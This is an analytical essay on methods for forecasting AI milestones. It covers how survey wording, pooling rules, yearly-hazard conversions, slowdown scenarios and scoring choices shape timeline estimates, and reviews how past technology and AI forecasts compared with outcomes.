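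Nobody knows whether forecasts are more accurate when respondents give a probability for a named year or a year for a named probability, so Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight. Naming a year may suggest to respondents that it is a reasonable date. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 90% leaves no natural answer for someone who thinks it never will. The mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years, so some people seem to have typed enormous numbers instead.

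One remedy is to ask every forecaster both questions. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group whose record comes mostly from short-range questions, did this when eight of its members forecast when an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the AI. Each member's answers were consistent. For example, the member who gave a 50% chance by 2050 also named 2050 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

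Each respondent's three answers do not give a full distribution, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to them. This curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that the poorest fits matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that pass through every point barely changed the combined result. The expected time would probably change more, because it depends on the late crossings that a poor gamma fit can remove.

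### All tasks or all occupations

Another 774 respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, compared with 2047 for the forecast about all tasks. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates ought to be close.

Grace and colleagues aren't certain what causes the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after answering others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after naming a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

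The gap has persisted since the first survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that its 352 respondents put the 50% date for all occupations 122 years away. The 50% date for all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey asked earlier participants some of the 2016 questions again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

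Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. He prefers to combine the two questions with equal weight, which puts the 50% date at 2073. That is reasonable if both questions describe the same event in different words. If respondents understood them as different thresholds, 2073 doesn't estimate when either will be crossed.

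About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected human-level machines sooner, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the *FAQ* gives no results from it.

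### Expert opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer answers, from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. This survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

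The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

The experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes before 2100, and an 80% chance that it comes before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057, so 2050 should not be reported as the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

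The panel's answers also depended on the form of the question. Experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. But when asked directly when AI would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks, the median expert said 2030. Some experts may expect a slowdown after 2026, or people may extend a trend when asked about a date a few months away and become cautious when asked when a given level will be reached. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached a horizon of 3.1 hours.

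The AGI question is also hard to interpret because it concerns what panelists will *agree* on, as an earlier question from the same panel shows. Respondents estimated what share of panelists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and their average was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that a share is not a probability. A respondent who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose the scenario would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it. The institute then corrected the wording, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

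Other groups expect much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median forecaster expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. Participation was voluntary, and people who expect fast progress were probably keener to take part.

### From cumulative answers to yearly chances

Survey answers are mostly cumulative, such as "32% within 20 years". To convert them, suppose the survival probability falls from S₁ to S₂ over n years. If the conditional yearly chance is constant over that period, it is

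h = 1 − (S₂/S₁)^(1/n).

In 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. The probability that AGI has not arrived falls from 1 to 0.68 over the first 20 years, which implies a 1.9% chance of arrival each year if it hasn't arrived already. The probability then falls from 0.68 to 0.27 over the next 58 years, which implies a 1.6% chance each year on the same condition. Dividing the extra 41 percentage points by 58 years gives only 0.7%, because this is the average yearly chance without that condition.

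The table applies the formula to several forecasts. Their definitions differ, so changes in the chances within each row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Forecast | Chance of a crossing | Yearly chance in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 32% in 20 years, 73% by 2100 | 1.9%, 1.6% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 | about 5%, 3.1%, 1.3% |
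| AI researchers, 2023, asked for probabilities | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.0%, 2.5%, 1.7% |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked for years | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1%, 3.8%, 5.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 | 1.7%, 2.6%, 2.7%, 2.0% |

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the form of the question determines whether the yearly chance keeps rising. If the last yearly chance in each row continues indefinitely, the expected time is about 24 years for those who gave years and 59 for those who gave probabilities. Half of the 59 years comes from the period after year 40, which the survey's questions did not cover.

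A falling yearly chance has several possible explanations. The fall from 1.9% to 1.6% may be only rounding, because the chance would have been constant if the answer for 2100 had been 78% instead of 73%. It could also reflect a belief that AGI might never arrive. A 12% chance that it never does, combined with a constant 2.2% chance a year otherwise, reproduces both 2022 answers. Two of the eight forecasters in 2023 put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 80 to 90%, because a catastrophe might come first. Uncertainty about the speed of progress also makes the yearly chance fall over time, as the two-world example showed, and so does disagreement within the group. Finally, the forecasters may expect progress to slow once investment stops growing.

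Cumulative answers cannot distinguish these explanations, but answers to this question can: "If AGI has not arrived by 2042, what is the chance that it arrives in the following ten years?" Asking forecasters to explain their answers also shows whether news of continued fast progress in 2042 should raise that probability.

### Rules for combining forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives a threshold a 50% chance of being crossed each year and another gives it 2%. Their expected waits are 2 and 50 years. Four ways of combining the forecasts with equal weight give very different results.

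| What the rule averages | Median | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probabilities at each date | year 4 | 26 years |
| Yearly chances | year 3 | 3.8 years |
| Dates at each probability | year 18 | 26 years |
| Odds at each date (geometric mean) | year 4 | 4.9 years |

Averaging the cumulative probabilities is right if one of the forecasters has the correct yearly chance of a crossing and nobody knows which. Each year without a crossing then shifts weight to the slower forecaster, as in the two-world example. After the first such year, that forecaster's weight rises from 50% to 66%.

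If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of crossing each year and another gives 2%, averaging the two gives 26% every year. This assumes that the true chance lies between the two figures. It also keeps the forecasters' weights equal forever. After ten years without a crossing, the first forecaster would still get half the weight, despite having given such a wait a probability of 1 in 1,024.

Averaging the two medians, year 1 and year 35, gives year 18. This makes sense if both forecasters are estimating the same date and their errors cancel out. Here, though, the first forecaster gives less than a one in 100,000 chance of waiting until year 18 or later. If the rule also averages the dates at every other probability, the expected time is 26 years, the same as under the first rule, because averaging the dates also averages the expected times.

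The geometric mean of odds multiplies the two forecasters' odds at each date and takes the square root. It gives extreme forecasts much more influence than the ordinary average does. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5% for both pairs, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He considers the rule advisable only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. In the earlier example, the first forecaster is nearly certain of a crossing within ten years, so the combined forecast keeps little of the second forecaster's long wait.

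Some of these rules fail on real survey data. Many of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 100%, which make the odds zero or infinite. Averaging dates fails too, because a few huge answers dominate the mean. The mean answer for the 50% date for all tasks was 1,310 years, though the median was 20. Adamczewski therefore uses the median respondent at each date, but with very low confidence that this improves on the average of probabilities. The median ignores how far the minority's forecasts are from the majority's. If two forecasters say 50% a year and a third says 2%, the median rule gives an expected time of 2 years and the average of probabilities gives 18.

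The choice of pooling rule matters little when forecasters agree. Samotsvety's eight members gave chances between 20% and 40% for AGI by 2030, and three pooling rules all produced 30% or 31%. The average date by which they gave AGI a 90% chance, 2164, is less reliable because it leaves out the two members who thought the probability would never reach 90%. Counting those two as "never" gives a median 90% date between 2200 and 2250, and no finite average.

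For a broader group, disagreement accounts for much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each date keeps both sources of variation, but averaging their dates at each probability removes the differences between experts. This would make the combined standard deviation about 30% smaller if all the experts were equally uncertain. Averaging dates is justified only if the experts' errors cancel out. For AGI, averaging probabilities is the safer default, because the experts disagree about how the world works and one side may be wrong.

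### Shared evidence and weights

None of these rules accounts for where the forecasters got their information. Suppose the odds of a crossing within ten years start at 1 to 3, or 25%, and a new result multiplies them by three, to 50%. Two forecasters who have both read about this result will both say 50%, and their combined forecast should also be 50%. If each has instead seen a different, independent result of the same strength, both will still say 50%, but the combined forecast should multiply the starting odds by three twice, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Since the individual forecasts are the same in both cases, whoever combines them has to find out what evidence each forecaster used.

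Shared errors also limit the value of a large sample. If n forecasts have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are as accurate as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 2. The 1,714 answers in the 2023 survey therefore give a precise estimate of AI researchers' opinion, but not of the crossing date.

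Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, observe that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that agreement between "independent" methods strengthens the signal, though they add that all the methods share significant limitations. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than they suggest, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all watched the same AI systems come out, and METR's time horizons feed into both the trend lines and the simulation models. Treating the methods as independent would count those measurements several times.

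A forecaster who uses several methods must also decide how much weight to give each. The weights should change with experience, as they do for Davidson's candidate rules, but few long-range forecasts have had time to be tested, and short-range ones often don't show which method is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI soon did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it late. That result gives almost no reason to change the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a clearer difference over 18 months, with AI experts' forecasts closer to the outcomes than superforecasters'.

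The weights therefore remain largely a matter of judgement, and their effect differs between the median and the expected time. In the example with chances of 50% and 2% a year, raising the slower forecaster's weight from 50% to 60% moves the median from year 4 to year 10 but the expected time only from 26 to 31 years. Cutting that weight to 10% brings the median to year 2 and the expected time to 6.8 years. Publishing results for two or three sets of weights shows readers how much the estimates depend on them.

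### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many forecasts, including those from the AI Futures Model, leave out deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster can add a slowdown as a *competing event*, an event that can happen first and prevent the crossing.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of crossing a threshold each year, and each year without a crossing brings a 10% chance of a lasting halt. Every year of development then ends with a crossing (20%), a halt (8%) or neither (72%). The chance of ever crossing the threshold is

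0.2 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …) = 0.2/0.28,

or about 71%.

| | No halt possible | 10% chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever crossing | 100% | 71% |
| Median time | year 4 | year 4 |
| Still uncrossed after 10 years | 11% | 31% |
| Restricted mean with a 20-year cut-off | 4.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Expected time | 5 years | infinite |
| Average wait in the cases that cross | 5 years | 3.6 years |

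In the last row, the risk of a halt makes the average wait shorter because a halt has more time to occur when the crossing would have come late, so the cases that still cross are mostly early ones. The expected wait is 3.6 years if we count only cases where the crossing happens, and 5 years if we assume nobody stops it. The expert panel's median of 2050 is an estimate of the first kind, since it applies only if AGI comes before 2100. The AI Futures forecasts assume no halt, so the two are not directly comparable.

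The expected time is finite if halts are temporary. If every halt lasts d years and development then resumes as before, there are 0.4 halts on average before the crossing, so the expected time is 5 + 0.4d years. With five-year halts, it is 7 years.

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar applies the idea to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that voluntary or government-imposed slowing would delay it by at least a year. Oscar drew delays from the panel's combined forecast, which had a mean of about 8 months and a median of about 4, and added them to the AI Futures authors' forecasts from November 2026. This made their median dates 7 to 9 months later.

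The panel's answers suggest that a slowdown is less likely if the AI would otherwise arrive soon, whereas the calculation assumes that it is equally likely whenever the AI would arrive. Four members gave a 25 to 30% chance that the US government would cause at least a month's delay, and four gave 55 to 70%. The first group tended to expect the AI sooner, which leaves governments less time to act. If long delays happen mainly when progress is slow anyway, the median moves later by less than Oscar calculates. The expected time still rises by 8 months, as long as the average delay is the same. That average is uncertain, since the panel's estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17 to 80%.

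## How past forecasts of crossing dates turned out

Past accuracy would be the best basis for weighting forecasters and methods, but it is hard to measure because crossing dates may be decades away, and at any given time many of the forecast thresholds have not yet been crossed.

### Scoring a threshold that nobody has crossed

Forecasts are often scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the threshold was first crossed in year t, that probability is the unconditional chance of a first crossing in year t. If the threshold is still uncrossed after t years, the probability is the survival probability S(t), so a forecast can be scored before the crossing happens.

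Suppose, as before, that one forecaster gives a threshold a 50% chance of being crossed each year and another gives it 2%. The first forecaster's probability of three years without a crossing is 12.5% and the second's is 94%, so that outcome would be evidence of 7.5 to 1 in favour of the second. Their probabilities of a crossing in year 3 are 12.5% and 1.9%, so that outcome would be evidence of 6.5 to 1 in favour of the first.

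When a forecast gives an event only a small chance of happening by a certain date, we learn little about the forecast's accuracy if the event doesn't happen by then. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the evidence will favor a forecast of 1% over hers by a ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

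Another score adds up the squared errors for every year so far, and a lower total is better. Each year's error is the forecast probability of a crossing by then, minus 1 if the crossing had happened or 0 if it had not. After three years without a crossing, the total is 1.58 for the 50% forecaster and 0.005 for the 2% forecaster. Neither score tests the forecast probabilities for future years, which often account for most of the expected time.

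Looking only at thresholds that AI has already crossed makes forecasts seem too late. If 100 unrelated thresholds each have a constant yearly chance of being crossed and a median time of 10 years, about 29 will be crossed in the first five years, all before their median dates. A critic who examined only those 29 would conclude that the forecaster always underestimates the speed of progress, even if the forecaster had known the exact odds for all 100.

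Counting only forecasts whose deadlines have passed over-represents people who expect fast progress, because they name earlier dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and one had come true, a success rate of 20%. That rate excludes the six predictions still open, three of which it rated as on track.

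The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades them all. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only by being too early, so this record cannot reveal forecasts that were too late. With longer horizons, some questions are still unresolved when the forecasts are assessed. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and by June 2023 only 69 had a clear answer.

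A fair test fixes the list of thresholds in advance and scores them all on the same later date, using S(t) for those not yet crossed. Forecasts of a *level* on a given date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, also avoid both biases if the scorer waits until that date.

### Tests on the costs of technologies

The largest tests compare forecast levels with actual levels, rather than forecast crossing dates with actual dates. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible starting year, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, projected that trend up to 20 years ahead and compared the projected costs with the actual ones, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the size of the technology's recent yearly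 fluctuations so that they could pool stable technologies with volatile ones.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the random-walk formula predicts. But when Farmer and Lafond assumed independent yearly shocks, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they simulated many copies of the whole data set and repeated the forecasts on each. The real errors were well outside the range that independent shocks produced, but were consistent with a model in which 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next.

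The factor of two has two causes. Correlated shocks reinforce one another, which by the formula makes the squared error at long horizons about 1.7 times as large. Five correlated changes also tend to vary less than the process as a whole, so a forecaster who measures volatility from them tends to underestimate it. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, but direct estimates from the individual technologies average about 0.25. The correction may therefore also compensate for things the model leaves out, such as changes in the speed of a trend.

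The next table uses the formula to give the standard deviation of the forecast error, in years of average progress. It assumes that the forecast is based on five yearly changes and that yearly shocks are 0.76 times as large as the average yearly improvement, the ratio that Farmer and Lafond's fitted line approaches for fast-improving technologies.

| Forecast horizon | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
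|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.2 years | 5.4 years |

A forecast that puts a crossing five years away can easily be wrong by three years, even for a technology that has improved steadily. This ratio of error to forecast length may not hold for AI. The fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months, whereas METR's time horizon has recently doubled in less than four months.

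The errors probably understate the risk that a trend will stop. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies using their complete records, including the years being forecast. They left out nuclear electricity, for instance, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be included. Even among the 53, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant for horizons of up to 11 years.

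Forecast errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, which suggests that most of these trends kept a fairly constant pace. But in recent AI forecasting, the shorter, faster trend predicted 2026 better than the long one.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the exercise for 51 technologies with a second method, which predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. It also tested the whole forecast distribution by recording the percentile at which each actual cost fell. If the distributions are right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution, and the results were compatible with that. The second method did only slightly better, even though it used the actual future production figures. When one method's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar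 amount. Production of most of these goods grew exponentially, which made cumulative production and time nearly interchangeable as predictors, so agreement between the two methods would have been very weak evidence for either.

Forecasts from more elaborate models did much worse for solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) examined 2,905 projections from models of the energy system and the economy. The projected cost of solar installations fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection had it falling by more than 6% a year. The actual cost fell by 15% a year. At 2.6%, costs take 26 years to halve, and at 15% they take a little over four. Way and colleagues attribute the error partly to modellers' assumptions about how fast solar power could spread and how cheap it could ever become.

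*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of energy costs against actual 2019 costs. The ranges extrapolated by statistical models contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology.

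### AI forecasts that were too late

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions settled. Four were about AI. Three of these were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of the four questions a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems achieved the gold-medal performance in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

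Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two trivial rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

Forecasters who knew the AI trend well also underestimated its speed. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best measured model had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by year-end. She chose a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. It succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In early March she published a new guess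 of more than 100 hours.

That revision may have been too large. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 80 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January forecast implied about a 2% chance of 80 hours or more, assuming her uncertainty followed a bell curve when measured in doublings. An outcome of 80 hours would be far above that forecast but below her revised one.

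An expert panel forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Its survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was 3 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so the model passed it more than seven months early. Measured in doublings, the model also covered almost nine-tenths of the growth that the experts had expected by December. Horizons rise in jumps when companies release models, so a forecast made just before a release can look worse than one made just after it. Even so, this much growth in three weeks is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of seven months.

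Todd compared forecasts from several groups with outcomes up to October 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
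| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

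He traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When a benchmark is new, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

The comparison is partly affected by the bias towards early crossings. In October, it could already be clear that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but seldom that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue may yet turn out to be too high. The benchmark scores for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because they are levels on a fixed date.

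The 2054 figure comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. It looks absurd now, though we can tell little from a median alone about how surprised the forecaster should be. If the yearly chance of a crossing is constant and the cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2054, the probability of a crossing within the first 21 months is about 4%. A researcher with that forecast missed badly, but no worse than the superforecasters, who gave 2.3% for the Olympiad.

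### AI forecasts that were too early

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, gives dated figures. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%. At a constant 90%, an event the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen in late June 2027, and at 70%, in February 2028.

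Events can also fall behind a scenario because its starting point was wrong. AI Futures Project acknowledges that AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025. The group's estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about what the scenario had assumed for early 2025. On that measure, events were most of a year late from the start, and the delay need not grow. The scenario was also too slow in places. It gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

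The four failed predictions in AI Forecast Ledger were bolder. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024. The site grades his prediction by employment, although he was talking about performance, and AI could cross those two thresholds decades apart. The other three were company leaders' predictions for 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human.

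Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes among experts and 320,000 among superforecasters. The same people, using the same methods, predicted that AI would cross thresholds later than it did, so their errors did not all run in one direction.

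### Many misses can be one surprise

AI forecasts share a trend, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If models improve faster than expected, benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all tend to exceed their forecasts. Many forecasts being too low is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the errors were independent. With independent errors, twenty forecasts that each had an even chance of being too low would all be too low only about once in a million times.

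A moderate correlation between forecast errors makes it much more likely that all the forecasts miss in the same direction. If the errors follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all n forecasts will be too low with probability 1/(n + 1), or one in 21 for twenty forecasts. Each error then behaves like its own random draw minus a draw shared by all the errors, where all the draws have equal spread. The forecasts are all too low only if the shared draw is the largest of the n + 1 draws, and each draw is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that they are all too high is the same. Eight successive models all had horizons above the trend line of Malo and colleagues, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of that from one in 256 to one in nine.

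Correlation between outcomes also weakens comparisons between forecasters. Multiplying the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the tournament's four AI questions gives odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts over the superforecasters. But if all four outcomes followed from one surprise and together carry only as much information as a single typical question, the odds are 2.8 to 1. Those lower odds are a reason to give the experts somewhat more weight on AI, but not to ignore the superforecasters.

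The 2,905 solar projections are an extreme case. Every one was too low, but they came from models with similar assumptions about the same technology in the same decade, so they are closer to one failed forecast than to thousands. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports a similar warning about the comparison with 2019 costs, which covered one period and a group of correlated technologies.

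Different forecasters' revisions are also not independent. In 2026 Cotra and the AI Futures forecasters all moved their dates earlier after seeing much the same models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A forecaster who has already taken those models into account should not revise again because others did. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is further evidence about the same trend, but from a later period.

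### Shifting and widening current forecasts

After a run of misses, a forecaster should move dates further if the misses come from a lasting habit of underestimating growth than if they come from a surprise that will not recur. If the lasting error in the forecast growth rate and each year's one-off surprise have the same standard deviation, the forecaster should carry half of the average miss forward after one year, as when updating an uncertain drift. After k years with the same average miss, the fraction is k/(k + 1). Asking more questions in the same year measures that year's surprise more precisely but does little to show whether it will recur.

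If a threshold is 6 doublings away and growth is forecast at 2 doublings a year, the expected wait is 3 years. If the first year then brings 3 doublings, the original forecast would leave 2 years to go, but updating the level and keeping the old growth rate leaves 1.5 years. Raising the forecast growth rate by half the miss, to 2.5 doublings a year, leaves 1.2 years, and raising it by the full miss, to 3, leaves 1 year. In both cases, updating the level accounts for at least half of the correction, and it requires no view about the forecaster's bias.

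A forecaster who has refitted the trend to 2026 data has already made both corrections. Moving the dates even earlier because past forecasts were too late would correct for the same error twice. Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Cotra's January forecast is a reason for some caution, since she had allowed for the faster trend and was still too low.

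The case for widening the ranges is stronger than the case for shifting them further, because it is based on evidence from dozens of technologies as well as AI. Farmer and Lafond's results imply doubling the squared error, which makes a range about 1.4 times as wide. For a trend fitted to a few years of data with independent errors, a range of ten months should become at least 14 months. The range should widen in both directions, because the recent AI misses justify more weight on early dates, while hydrogen, carbon capture and the technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out show that progress can also stall.

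The size of any shift should also depend on the kind of threshold. Most of the thresholds that AI crossed earlier than forecast were on tests whose answers a program or a mathematician can check. Several of the predictions whose dates were too early required employers to reorganise work around AI. Revenue is an exception because it also grew faster than most people expected, but Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. If AI passes a benchmark two years earlier than forecast, that is therefore good evidence about when it will pass the next benchmark, but much weaker evidence about when it will replace a profession.
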